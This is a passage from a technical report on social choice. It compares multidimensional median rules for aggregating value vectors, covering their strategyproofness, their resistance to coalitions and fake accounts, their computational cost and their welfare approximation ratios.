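Here u·x is everyone's reports measured along direction u, and MAD is the median distance of those numbers from their median. Rousseeuw and Hubert take the midpoint when there are two middle values. Along the first axis, the reports are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the median is 0, the MAD is 1.5, and Ana's −1 scores 0.67. Over all directions, the point (1/3, 0) has an outlyingness of 0.33. The projection median, (0.27, 0.09), has the lowest possible outlyingness, 0.27.

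### Why the units stop mattering

All four medians are *affine equivariant*. If A is any invertible matrix and b any vector, then

median(Ax₁ + b, …, Axₙ + b) = A · median(x₁, …, xₙ) + b

An affine transformation can rotate, stretch or slant the space. Straight lines stay straight and reports stay on the same side of them, so Tukey depths don't change. Triangles still contain the same points, so simplicial depths don't change either. Every area is multiplied by the same factor, so the Oja median still has the smallest total area. For the projection median, the numerator and denominator change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

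Suppose the designer replaces candour with the sum of privacy and candour. The reports become (−1, 1), (−2, −2), (2, 2) and (1, 0), and the diagonals of the quadrilateral they form cross at (1/3, 1/3). Subtracting privacy from the second coordinate gives (1/3, 0), as before. The coordinate-wise median of the new reports is (−1, 0), which converts back to (−1, 1) instead of the original (−1, 0), so this median isn't affine equivariant. *Computing the Oja Median in R* notes that the geometric median isn't either.

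Affine equivariance is most useful for learned features, which the data determine only up to an invertible matrix. An affine equivariant median changes by the same matrix as people's vectors, so two training runs that differ only in this way give every response the same aggregate score.

### What depth means in a vote

Suppose a group of n people considers moving from point z to point y. If each person prefers points closer to their own, only those nearer to y than to z will support the move, and they all lie on y's side of a line through z. If z has Tukey depth k, at least k people lie on the line or on its other side, so at most n − k people support any one move away from z.

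At (−1, 0), Ana, Chi and Dee would all support a small step in the direction (3, 2). At (1/3, 0), no change has more than two supporters. The Tukey median minimises the largest majority that could form against it. Nehring and Puppe (2024) note in *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information* that it is therefore the outcome of the minimax voting rule when people care about Euclidean distance. The same guarantee holds for other ways of weighting and linking the coordinates, as long as everyone uses the same one.

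Nehring and Puppe also defend the Tukey median for cases where people may weight and link the coordinates differently. They imagine an evaluator who knows everyone's ideal point and knows that losses are quadratic, but doesn't know how anyone weights or links the coordinates and has no reason to expect one person to differ from another. The evaluator compares outcomes in pairs by the range of votes each could expect. They prove that at least one outcome always survives every comparison, and that any such outcome is a Tukey median. Without the assumption that people are alike, the winner is usually the ideal point that the most people share, even if only two people share it and it lies at the edge of the group.

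### Centerpoints

Every set of reports has a *centerpoint*, a point with a Tukey depth of at least n/(d + 1). Richard Rado first showed this in 1947, according to *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017).

The proof uses every half-space that contains more than dn/(d + 1) of the reports. Each leaves out fewer than n/(d + 1) reports, so any d + 1 of these half-spaces together leave out fewer than n, and at least one report is in all d + 1. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets share a point, then all the sets do. The common point is a centerpoint because if it had fewer than n/(d + 1) reports on one side, the opposite side would be one of these half-spaces and would exclude it.

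The guarantee weakens as value vectors gain dimensions. With d dimensions, up to d/(d + 1) of the group can favour the same change to a centerpoint, which is two thirds for two dimensions and ten elevenths for ten. A group split into d + 1 equal camps at the corners of a simplex reaches this limit, but the largest possible share is much smaller for many groups. If ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, at most half the group can favour any one change to that centre, however many dimensions there are. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that when a large group's ideal points have a concave density, no change from the mean can win more than about 64% support.

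Several points often tie for the greatest depth. *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) notes that any point in the convex hull of deep points is at least as deep as the shallowest of them. The tied points therefore form a convex region, and its centroid is usually chosen as the median. For the three single-minded reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every point of the triangle between them has depth 1, and the centroid is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Points outside the convex hull of the reports have depth 0, so if all reports sum to the same total, the Tukey median does too.

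### The cost of computing them

Chan, Har-Peled and Jones (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth*, compute the exact Tukey median of n people's vectors in time proportional to n log n when each vector has two coordinates. With d > 2 coordinates, their time grows as n^(d − 1), which they think is close to the best possible. For 1,000 people with ten coordinates each, that is about 10²⁷ steps. Even checking a proposed answer is hard. *Approximating Tverberg Points in Linear Time for Any Fixed Dimension* (2011) cites a proof by Shang-Hua Teng that deciding whether a given point is a centerpoint is coNP-hard when the number of coordinates can vary, so a method that is fast for any number of coordinates is unlikely.

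The other medians are no easier to compute. The best algorithm that Rousseeuw and Hubert list for the simplicial median takes time proportional to n⁴ for n points in the plane. For the same 1,000 people with ten numbers each, directly evaluating the Oja median's total at one candidate point means adding about 2.6 × 10²³ volumes. The projection median requires searching over every direction.

A designer can accept a point with less depth. Any d + 2 points can be split into two sets whose convex hulls meet, and a point where they meet is called a *Radon point*. For our four people, it is where the diagonals cross. Any half-space that contains a Radon point also contains at least one report from each set. Algorithms use this property by repeatedly replacing random groups of d + 2 points with their Radon points, which gradually eliminates shallow points.

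Da Fonseca and Dutta (*Centerpoints with Few Radon Points*, 2026) reduced the number of replacements needed. Dutta and Pisula (*Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*, 2026) instead split each random group into more than two sets whose convex hulls meet, which guarantees more depth. The table leaves out logarithmic factors in the running times and small adjustable losses in depth.

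| Method | Guaranteed depth, as a share of n | With ten numbers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Tukey median | 1/(d + 1) | 9.1% | n^(d − 1) |
| Har-Peled and Jones (2019) | 1/(d + 2)² | 0.7% | d⁷ |
| Da Fonseca and Dutta | 1/(4(d + 1)(d + 2)) | 0.2% | d⁶ |
| Dutta and Pisula | c/(d log d log log d) | depends on the constant c | d^5.5 |

A guarantee of 0.2% ensures only that at least two people in a group of 1,000 would oppose any given change. The algorithm may find a much deeper point, but confirming this is difficult. The obvious check is to try random directions and count the reports on each side. *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira, 2023) studies this check for data from log-concave distributions with equal spread in every direction. A reasonable number of directions gives accurate results for depths near zero or near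 the maximum of one half, but intermediate depths require exponentially many.

### One lie that defeats all four

Depth doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If Ana reports (−1, 0), that point becomes the outcome under all four medians.

The point (−1, 0) lies on the edge of the triangle formed by Ben, Chi and Dee, so each side of any ruler through it now has Ana's false report and at least one other. Its Tukey depth is therefore 2, while every other point has a depth of at most 1. All four triangles of reports contain (−1, 0), counting the flat one formed by Ana, Ben and Chi. It also has the lowest total area, 2. Under these three medians, Ana's distance from the outcome falls from 2.40 to 2.00, as it does under the geometric median.

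The projection median moves for a different reason. Three of the four reports now have a second number of 0, so the MAD in that direction is 0 and any point with a different second number is infinitely outlying. Among the remaining points, (−1, 0) is the least outlying. Ana's distance falls from 2.29 to 2.00.

### Why the Tukey median can't be repaired

One example doesn't establish whether the Tukey median is strategyproof for other group sizes. If people care only about distance and the centroid breaks ties, the answer follows from Jia's theorem whenever there are at least three people and two coordinates.

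The Tukey median treats everyone's reports alike. If everyone reports the same point, only that point has positive depth, so the rule is unanimous. Shifting all the reports shifts the deepest region and its centroid by the same amount, so the rule is translation equivariant. If n is greater than d + 1, some point has a depth of at least 2. Whatever one person reports, a point that deep must lie in the convex hull of the other people's reports, so each person's influence is bounded.

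In smaller groups, one person can have unbounded influence on the Tukey median. If n is at most d + 1 and the reports form a simplex, every point in the simplex has depth 1. The centroid of the deepest points is therefore the mean of the reports, which one person can move almost anywhere.

For larger groups, Jia's theorem says that a strategyproof rule with these properties must select fixed ranks along fixed axes. When all the reports rotate, the Tukey median rotates with them, but no fixed-axis rule does this for every profile. A half-turn in the plane of two axes turns the kth smallest number on each into the kth largest, so a fixed-axis rule could rotate with the reports only if it selected the middle rank of an odd group. But that rule's outcome can change when the axes turn, as in the earlier example with one person at (0, 0) and the rest split equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The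 Tukey median therefore isn't strategyproof.

A different tie-break helps in only one case. If the tie-break treats people alike and shifts with the reports, the theorem still applies, even in small groups, because Jia shows that bounded influence follows when one dissenter can't overturn the agreement of everyone else. The Tukey median meets this condition, since a point that n − 1 people share has depth n − 1. To resist manipulation, the rule would therefore have to select fixed ranks while always choosing a deepest point. If the reports lie on a diagonal line, any ranks other than the middle ones can take the outcome off the line, where the depth is 0. With an odd group of five or more, the middle ranks fail on the profile just described, because (0, 0) has depth 1 and the points between the two camps are deeper.

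The only remaining case is groups of three. When they choose two numbers, every point in the triangle formed by their reports ties for deepest, unless the reports lie on one line. Either way, the coordinate-wise median is a deepest point. Breaking ties with it makes the Tukey median strategyproof, but only because the two rules are then the same. With three or more numbers, the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the triangle, so this exception no longer holds.

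### How much a person can gain

Nehring and Puppe prove that if k people misreport, the true depth of the point chosen by a depth-based median is at most 2k lower than that of the honest median. Each false report changes the depth of any point by at most 1, so k of them can lower the honest median's depth by at most k and raise another point's depth by at most k. No published result limits how much closer a person can bring a depth-based median to their ideal point by lying.

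For a group spread smoothly around a dense centre, this can be a strong limit. If the depths for 1,000 people exactly matched a normal distribution, a fall from 500 to 498 would correspond to a distance of 0.005 standard deviations. But if the group is split into separate camps, a small loss of depth can mean a large change in the outcome. Suppose 100 people share Ben's ideal point, 100 share Chi's and 100 share Dee's, and Ana is the only other person. The honest outcome is still (1/3, 0), now with depth 101. Ana can still move it to (−1, 0), whose true depth is 100. This brings the outcome 0.40 closer to her ideal point, the same gain as in the group of four, although she is now one of 301 people.

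No α works for every group, either. If Ben is at (−10, 0), Chi at (10, 0), Dee at (10, −1) and Ana at (0, 1), the diagonals cross at (5, 0), which is 5.10 from Ana. If she reports (0, 0), the outcome moves there, which is 1 from her true position. Replacing each 10 with a larger number makes the ratio of these distances as large as we like. The same example works for the Tukey, simplicial and Oja medians. It is an open question whether any of them has a limit on this ratio for large groups with smooth distributions, like the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved for the geometric median.

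A designer who wants to guarantee that people gain little by misreporting can choose the outcome partly at random. *Private Center Points and Learning of Halfspaces* (Beimel, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that protects privacy by making deeper points exponentially more likely. Suppose each extra unit of depth makes a point about 5% more likely. A false report changes each depth by at most 1, so it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. If utilities run from 0 to 1, misreporting can raise a person's expected utility by at most 0.105, which makes the rule ε-strategyproof for ε = 0.105.

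The drawback is less depth. On a grid of 100 by 100 possible outcomes, the standard analysis guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the chosen point's depth is within about 245 of the deepest grid point's. That could be acceptable for 10,000 people but would be useless for 100. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

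## Guarding against coalitions and fake participants

So far, this report has mostly considered people who lie alone and for their own benefit. An open survey also has to cope with people who make deals with each other and operators who register many accounts. These threats need different defences because partners in a deal can betray each other, a risk that an operator controlling all the accounts doesn't face.

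### How many bad reports each median withstands

The table gives each rule's breakdown point as a share of all reports, including fake ones, for n honest people and d coordinates. Most figures come from comparisons by Rousseeuw and Hubert and from *Computing the Oja Median in R*.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/(n + 1), close to 0 | Any group |
| Oja median | 2/(n + 2), close to 0 | Two coordinates |
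| Simplicial median | At most 1/(d + 2) | Any group |
| Tukey median | 1/(d + 1) | Worst case |
| Tukey median | About 1/3 | Large, symmetric group with d ≥ 2; attacker only adds reports |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | Any group |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | Any group |
| Projection median | About 1/2 | Many more people than coordinates, few of them on any one hyperplane |

The figure for the coordinate-wise median follows from counting. On each coordinate, at least half of all reports are at or below the median. If the median were below every honest number, all of those reports would be fake, so there would be at least as many fake reports as honest ones. The same argument applies above the highest honest number. An attacker with fewer fake reports than the n honest ones therefore can't move the outcome outside the smallest box that contains the honest reports.

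If adding the same vector to every report moves a rule's result by that vector, the rule cannot withstand an attacker who controls half the reports. Rousseeuw and Hubert explain that the attacker can replace that half with a copy of the other half, shifted far away, and the rule cannot distinguish the genuine reports from the copies.

A default value can raise the breakdown point above 1/2, because the result no longer has to move by the same amount when every report does. In the earlier group of nine, where seven people must agree before a weight leaves 0, an attacker would need seven of the nine reports to move the weight arbitrarily far. But three reports are enough to block any increase, a kind of damage that the breakdown point doesn't measure.

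The geometric median's figure of 1/2 follows from the balance of pulls. Suppose all n honest reports lie within distance R of some centre, and an attacker adds m fake ones, where m is less than n. From far away, all the honest people pull in nearly the same direction, so m pulls can't balance n. Working out the angles shows that the outcome stays within

R · n / √(n² − m²)

of the centre. With 1,000 honest people and 500 fake reports, it can end up at most 15% further out than R. With 900 fake reports, the limit is 2.3 times R.

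### Why the Tukey median is weaker

The Tukey median's worst case follows from the centerpoint theorem. With n honest reports and m fake ones in d dimensions, some point has a depth of at least (n + m)/(d + 1). A point outside the honest group's convex hull has a depth of at most m, because some hyperplane through it has all the honest reports strictly on one side. An attacker can therefore move the outcome outside the hull only if m ≥ (n + m)/(d + 1), which simplifies to m ≥ n/d.

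For 1,000 people and 50 coordinates, that is 20 fake accounts, or 2% of the total. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians would withstand 999. However, 20 fake accounts won't break the median for every group of honest people. Liu and colleagues found the exact number needed when no more than d reports lie on any one hyperplane. The attacker puts all the fake reports at one distant point, in the direction from which the honest group looks least centred. In this example, the number needed is between 20 and 476, depending on how the honest reports are arranged.

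Large, symmetric groups typically reach the high end of that range. Any point inside such a group lies on some hyperplane that also passes through the centre, and at most about half of the n honest people are on the side away from the fake reports. A distant point with n/2 fake reports is just as deep, and those fakes are a third of all reports, so the breakdown point is 1/3. Liu, Luo and Zuo (2018), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, proved that this limit also holds when many reports lie on one hyperplane, provided that the underlying distribution is symmetric in this sense and no hyperplane through its centre carries positive probability. Survey answers often lie on one hyperplane because people choose from a few round numbers.

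An attacker who can hijack real accounts is more dangerous than one who can only add new ones. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) showed that when an attacker can replace reports, the guarantee for symmetric groups falls to 1/4 in three or more dimensions. In its example, four equal camps sit at the corners of a square. If the attacker lifts one camp to height z above the square, the camps form a tetrahedron in which every point has the same depth. Its centroid is at height z/4, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

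### Damage below the breakdown point

A breakdown point of 1/2 rules out unlimited damage, but the damage can still be large. Suppose honest people's vectors are normally distributed, with uncorrelated coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker controls 10% of all reports and makes every number in them high.

Honest reports make up 90% of the total, so the median on each coordinate moves up until 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of honest people are below it, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. Because this happens on all d coordinates, the outcome moves a distance of 0.14√d. For a small fraction ε of bad reports, the distance is about 1.25ε√d.

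The geometric median has a similar weakness. When the number of coordinates d is large, most honest people are about √d from the centre, in directions almost at right angles to the attack. If the outcome moves a distance r, each of them pulls it back with a force of only about r/√d. Attackers with 10% of the reports can therefore move the outcome about 0.11√d before the honest pull balances theirs. The next table shows how far the same share of reports can move each median in a very large group.

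| Coordinates | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Tukey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | At most 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | At most 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.79 | At most 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 3.54 | At most 0.28 |

The limits for the Tukey median come from a theorem by Zhu and colleagues, which bounds how much deeper fake reports can make a point look. With 10% fake reports, the outcome's depth among honest people is still at least 38.9%. If the honest reports follow a normal distribution, every point that deep is within 0.28 standard deviations of the centre, however many coordinates there are.

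The factor √d also appears outside this calculation. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) cites a proof that, given enough samples from a spherical normal distribution, an attacker who corrupts a fraction ε of them can move the geometric median by at least a constant times ε√d. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the attacker can do this by placing all the corrupted samples in the same direction from the mean.

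Whether a shift of this size matters depends on what the group uses the vector for. With 50 coordinates, moving the outcome 0.99 from the centre increases a typical honest person's distance from it only from 7.07 to 7.14. But in the direction of the attack, the outcome is now more extreme than 84% of honest people. With 1,000 coordinates, it is more extreme than all but about one in 200,000. An attacker who cares about one particular combination of features can therefore get an extreme outcome on it without making most people noticeably worse off overall.

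The fake reports needn't look suspicious either. A report of 0.5 on all 50 coordinates has the full effect on the coordinate-wise median. Yet it is only 3.5 from the centre, half as far as a typical honest report, so a filter that removes outliers would remove honest reports first.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) describes the geometric median's robustness as independent of dimension. This is consistent with the table because its bound for the geometric median is a multiple of how spread out the honest reports are, and in the normal example that spread grows with √d. The paper's bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of √d, which comes from combining separate bounds for each coordinate.

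The Tukey median's advantage is hard to use in practice. The group must be roughly symmetric, with plenty of people near the centre. Zhu and colleagues' result also requires a number of people proportional to d/ε², which is 5,000 for 50 coordinates and 10% bad reports, times an unspecified constant. Computing the exact median for 50 coordinates is infeasible. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that every method known before 2016 either had an error that grew with the dimension or took too long to compute.

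Statisticians have since developed fast methods that largely avoid this dilemma. Many of these methods find directions in which the data vary more than expected, then remove or down-weight the reports responsible. That makes sense for faulty measurements, but a sincere minority with unusual values can look just like an attack.

### A deal between two people

Coalitions can also game the coordinate-wise median, even though no individual can. Take an invented group of five who rank outcomes by straight-line distance.

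| Person | Ideal point |
|---|---|
| Hal | (3, 0) |
| Joy | (0, 3) |
| Kit | (0, 0) |
| Lou | (3, −3) |
| Max | (−3, 3) |

If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is (0, 0), which is 3 away from both Hal and Joy. If Hal and Joy both report (1.5, 1.5) instead, the first numbers become −3, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the second numbers become the same values in a different order. The outcome moves to (1.5, 1.5), which is 2.12 from each of them. Hal helps raise the second number, which he wanted to stay at 0, and in return Joy helps raise the first. Kit, Lou and Max all end up further from the outcome.

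Hal can do better still by breaking the deal. If he goes back to reporting (3, 0) while Joy keeps her promise, the outcome is (1.5, 0). Hal is then 1.5 away, but Joy is 3.35 away, farther than if she had never made the deal. Joy could likewise gain by breaking the deal while Hal keeps it.

| | Joy keeps the deal | Joy reports truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Hal keeps the deal | Hal 2.12, Joy 2.12 | Hal 3.35, Joy 1.5 |
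| Hal reports truthfully | Hal 1.5, Joy 3.35 | Hal 3, Joy 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each of them does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. In any deal, strategyproofness guarantees that a person who goes back to telling the truth will be no worse off, though not necessarily better off.

### When deals fall apart

Some deals can survive any one person's defection. Peleg and Sudhölter give an example with three people and three proposals, each of which needs two votes. Each person gains 4 from their own proposal and loses a little from each of the others:

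| Person | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | +4 |

If everyone votes honestly, each proposal gets one vote and fails. If all three agree to vote for everything, all the proposals pass and each person gains 1. No one can profit by defecting alone, because every proposal would still have at least two votes.

But two people can profit by defecting together. If persons 2 and 3 both return to honest voting, proposal 1 fails and the other two proposals pass. Persons 2 and 3 now gain 2 each, while person 1 loses 3.

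Peleg and Sudhölter proved that every generalized median voter scheme is *coalition-proof*, with any number of people and coordinates. This means that whenever a group has a deal that would benefit all its members, some smaller group within it would gain by breaking the deal, and the smaller group's own deal is stable in the same sense. The theorem assumes that coordinates take whole-number values, that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, and that preferences satisfy the box condition from earlier.

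The proof starts from the fact that a deal can change the outcome only if someone helps push a coordinate past the honest outcome and away from their own ideal value, as Hal did on the second coordinate. Anyone who does this has a reason to go back to reporting that coordinate truthfully. Peleg and Sudhölter consider a smallest possible group that would gain by doing so on some coordinate, and show that its members would also gain by reporting every coordinate truthfully at once.

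This protection depends on people being able to break their promises. If Joy can see Hal's report before she submits her own, or can punish him afterwards, the deal may hold. A deal may also hold if an organisation fills in its members' forms or pays for proof of how they voted. A designer who relies on coalition-proofness should therefore keep individual reports secret, even after the result is out, and shouldn't give participants receipts proving what they reported.

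### Rules that no coalition can game

A designer might prefer a rule under which no group can gain by agreeing to misreport. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018) proved in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* that with two or more coordinates, a deterministic and unanimous rule is group-strategyproof only if it is dictatorial. Their result covers Euclidean distance and every other strictly convex norm. Bordes and colleagues had already proved the Euclidean case in work dating back to 1990.

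The case of two people shows why. If the outcome were off the line between their reports, some point on the line would be closer to both, and they could get it by both reporting it. So the outcome must be on the line. Suppose it is at y, strictly between them. If the first person's ideal point moved to y, the outcome would have to stay at y, because otherwise that person could get y by reporting their old ideal point. The rule would then choose the first person's report over a different one from the second.

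Tang and colleagues show that a rule that does this once must always choose the first person's report, which contradicts the original outcome. This last step fails on a line because the leftmost-report rule can choose different people's reports in different profiles. In a plane, one person's ideal point can move around the other's, so there is no fixed left and right. The proof then extends the result to larger groups by treating several people as one.

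Randomizing the rule helps only a little. If a random rule is unanimous, shifts with the reports and is group-strategyproof, then two fixed people control it and everyone else's report is irrelevant. The outcome always lies on the line between those two people's reports. One such rule picks each of their reports with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2.

The theorem doesn't cover people who judge outcomes by L1 distance, because L1 distance isn't strictly convex. The coordinate-wise median isn't group-strategyproof for them either. Suppose three people have ideal points (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and two others are at (0, 0, 0). The median is (0, 0, 0), at L1 distance 2 from each of the three. If all three report (1, 1, 1), the median moves to (1, 1, 1), at distance 1 from each of them.

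### How much a coalition can gain

Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, proved that no fixed ε limits what a coalition can gain under generalized medians. This is mostly because the gain grows with the scale of the reports. Hal and Joy each cut their distance by 29%, and multiplying everyone's report by 1,000 leaves that percentage the same but raises the gain from 0.88 to 879. A designer who limits the range of permitted values also limits the possible gain.

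Sui and Boutilier also give a bound for a particular coalition. Each member's ideal point is the centre of a circle that passes through the honest outcome, and a deal that hurts no member must produce an outcome inside all of these circles. Under the coordinate-wise median, members who all want to move a coordinate in the same direction can't gain by changing their reports on it. A coalition that agrees on the direction of every change therefore has nothing to gain from a deal, and the risk comes from coalitions whose members want different things and can trade.

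Sui and Boutilier used ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 general election to see how much this matters with real preferences. They took the 3,800 ballots that ranked all nine candidates, estimated each voter's position in a plane, and drew 1,000 random groups for each setting. In each group, they looked for the coalition of two, five or eight people with the most to gain from misreporting.

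As the number of honest voters grew, the chance that at least one pair could profit rose from 9.7% to 100%, because there were more pairs. But the average gain of the most successful pair fell from 6.2% to 0.33% of its members' distance. These pairs also knew everyone else's report, which real coalitions rarely would.

The result is reassuring about small groups of friends, but less so about organised campaigns. The largest coalition had eight members, so coalitions were only a small share of the largest groups, which had 100 honest voters. The estimated positions also had only two coordinates, which leaves less room for trades than 50 would.

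### One person with several accounts

The reasons that deals between participants fail don't apply to one person who controls several accounts. If Hal takes over Joy's account, he has no partner who could betray him, and reporting (3, 0) from both accounts makes the outcome exactly (3, 0).

Hal could get the same outcome without touching Joy's account. Suppose all five people report honestly and Hal registers two extra accounts that repeat his own report. The first numbers are then −3, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the second numbers are −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, so the outcome is again (3, 0). The geometric median and the Tukey median also give exactly (3, 0) with two extra accounts. Under the mean, Hal could get this outcome without extra accounts by changing his own report.

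The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof in one sense. Someone with k accounts still does best by reporting their true values from all of them, but the extra accounts enlarge their menu. If the rule selects the rth smallest report and the other people's numbers on a coordinate are z(1), z(2) and so on in ascending order, then the owner can bring about any value from

z(r − k) to z(r)

With one account, these limits are neighbouring reports. Each extra account widens the gap between them by one report, until the owner can go past everybody else. Checking whether reports are sincere would not expose the fake accounts, because each one gives its owner's honest opinion.

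Under the geometric median, k accounts controlled by one person pull with k units of force, so that person can move the median to any point where everyone else's combined pull is at most k. Under the Tukey median, k identical reports give the reported point a depth of at least k, even if nobody else's report is near it.

Under a few rules, people who want an outcome near their ideal point gain nothing by registering extra accounts. Under the leftmost-report rule, someone who wants a higher outcome can't get it by adding reports, because the lowest one still decides. Extra accounts also don't help under a rule that keeps each weight at its default unless everyone wants to move it in the same direction, since they can't create unanimity. But a vandal can still lower the outcome without limit under the first rule, and can block any change under the second with one account on each side of the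 default. For the other rules, the designer has to limit each person to one account, for example by checking identities or inviting a random sample from a known list.

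## Measuring the welfare given up

The coordinate-wise median removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't always minimise social cost, the sum of everyone's distances from the outcome. The geometric median does, if everyone reports honestly. In the four-person example, the two rules compare as follows:

| Person | Distance to coordinate-wise median (−1, 0) | Distance to geometric median (1/3, 0) |
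|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Ben | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Chi | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Dee | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| Total | 8.24 | 7.61 |

The ratio is 1.08, so this group gives up about 8% by using the coordinate-wise median. But the geometric median's advantage depends on honest reports. If Ana tells her best lie, the geometric median moves to (−1, 0), and the true social cost is 8.24 under either rule.

### The worst case in a plane

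Some groups give up more than 8%. For two coordinates and an odd number n of people, Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that the approximation ratio of the coordinate-wise median is

√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1)

This ratio is 1.12 for three people, 1.20 for five and 1.40 for 101, and it approaches √2 (about 1.41) as the group grows. For an even number of people, it is exactly √2, the ratio for a group split equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1), like the pair in an earlier example.

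To find the worst case for groups with an odd number of people, Goel and Hann-Caruthers change a profile step by step without ever lowering the ratio. For example, they move one person's ideal point straight towards the geometric median, stopping before the coordinate-wise median changes. The geometric median stays where it is, so the lowest possible social cost falls by the full length of the move. The social cost at the coordinate-wise median falls by no more than that, so the ratio can't go down.

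With three people, such steps turn every profile into one with ideal points (t, 0), (−t, 0) and (0, 1), where t is at least √3. The coordinate-wise median is then (0, 0) and the geometric median is (0, 1), which gives a ratio of

(2t + 1) / (2√(t² + 1))

The ratio is highest at t = 2, where the social costs are 5 and 2√5 and the ratio is √5/2, or about 1.12. The third person's ideal point would be a good compromise, but the other two both report 0 as their second number and outvote the third person on it.

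### Why longer vectors cost little more

Value vectors often have far more than two numbers, and until 2025 the best guarantee for d coordinates was a ratio of √d. Reshef Meir published it in the appendix of a 2019 paper. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), and the L1 distance between two points is between 1 and √d times their Euclidean distance. It follows that:

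Euclidean total at the median
≤ L1 total at the median
≤ L1 total at the best point
≤ √d × Euclidean total at the best point

With 50 coordinates, the √d bound allows a ratio as high as 7.07, which would be a strong reason to avoid the coordinate-wise median. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, report that researchers generally believed the true ratio grew like √d. Several papers relied on the bound, although nobody had found groups whose ratio kept growing with d.

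The belief was wrong because the three steps can't all be tight at once. The first is tight only if each person differs from the median on a single coordinate, and the last only if each person differs from the best point by the same amount on every coordinate. Someone at (2, 0, …, 0) meets both conditions if the median is (0, …, 0) and the supposed best point is (1, …, 1). But with 50 coordinates, that person is 2 away from the median and 7.07 away from (1, …, 1), so a group of such people would prefer the median.

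*Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs* (Hastings, 2026) gives a short proof that the ratio never exceeds 3. Let D be the distance between the median and the best point. On each coordinate, at least half the people are at the median or on the far side of it from the best point, so on that coordinate they are at least as far from the best point as the median is. Combining the coordinates shows that people's average distance from the best point is at least D/2. Moving the outcome from the best point to the median adds at most D to each person's distance. Since D is at most twice the average distance, the total distance can at most triple.

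Gravin and Jia had already found a much lower limit for Euclidean distance:

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55

To derive it, they shift and rescale the group so that the median is at the origin and the best point f has length 1 and no negative coordinates. For a number λ between 0 and 1, someone with ideal point p contributes

g(p) = |p − f| − λ|p|

If these contributions add up to at least 0 in every group whose median is at the origin, the ratio is at most 1/λ. The problem is then to find the largest λ for which this condition holds.

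Let x be the share of f's squared length that lies on the coordinates where a given person is above the median. The lowest contribution that person can make is

√(1 − λ²) · √(1 − x) − λ√x

On each coordinate, half the group counts as above the median, so x averages 1/2 across the group. Gravin and Jia keep this average and drop the requirement that every coordinate balance separately. Their bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. In the worst case, some people have x = 1 and everyone else has x = 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13.

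They also describe groups that come arbitrarily close to this limit, given enough coordinates. About 42% of the people give every principle a weight of 1. Each of the others gives 13% of the principles a weight of about 3.15 and the rest a weight of 0. These choices are spread evenly across the principles, so exactly half the group supports each one. The lower median of every weight is therefore 0, even though everybody supports something and nobody opposes anything. Designers should check for this pattern when many participants have a few strong concerns.

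### No anonymous rule has a better guarantee

Jia proved that, for any number of coordinates and any group of at least three people, no anonymous deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio.

The proof supposes that a better rule exists. Jia moves all the reports together, further and further in a suitable direction, where any default built into the rule stops mattering. This yields a new rule that shifts with the reports and has no higher ratio. Because a ratio below n − 1 also limits each person's influence, the theorem described earlier implies that the new rule must select fixed ranks along fixed axes. The remaining step is to compare such rules with the median.

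Suppose a rule for five people selects the second smallest number on each of two coordinates. If an axis is reversed, the rule selects the fourth smallest number on it instead. Each axis can be reversed or not, which gives four rules, and their outcomes are the corners of a rectangle. The coordinate-wise median selects the third smallest number on each axis, so it lies in this rectangle. Social cost is a convex function of the outcome, so it can't be higher inside the rectangle than at the worst corner. Since reversing an axis doesn't change distances, all four rules have the same approximation ratio, and the median's ratio can't be higher than theirs.

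### What a default costs

Jia's result also covers medians with phantoms, so a default can't improve the worst case and may make it worse. Suppose a weight leaves its default only if s of n people want to move it in the same direction, where s is at least a strict majority. In the worst case, s − 1 people want the same change and the others want the default, so the ratio is the larger of 1 and

(s − 1) / (n − s + 1)

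Jia's example of five people and two phantoms at 0 requires four people to agree, and its ratio is 3/2. For the earlier group of nine, the costs are:

| People who must want an increase | Social cost for the nine reports | Ratio for the nine reports | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
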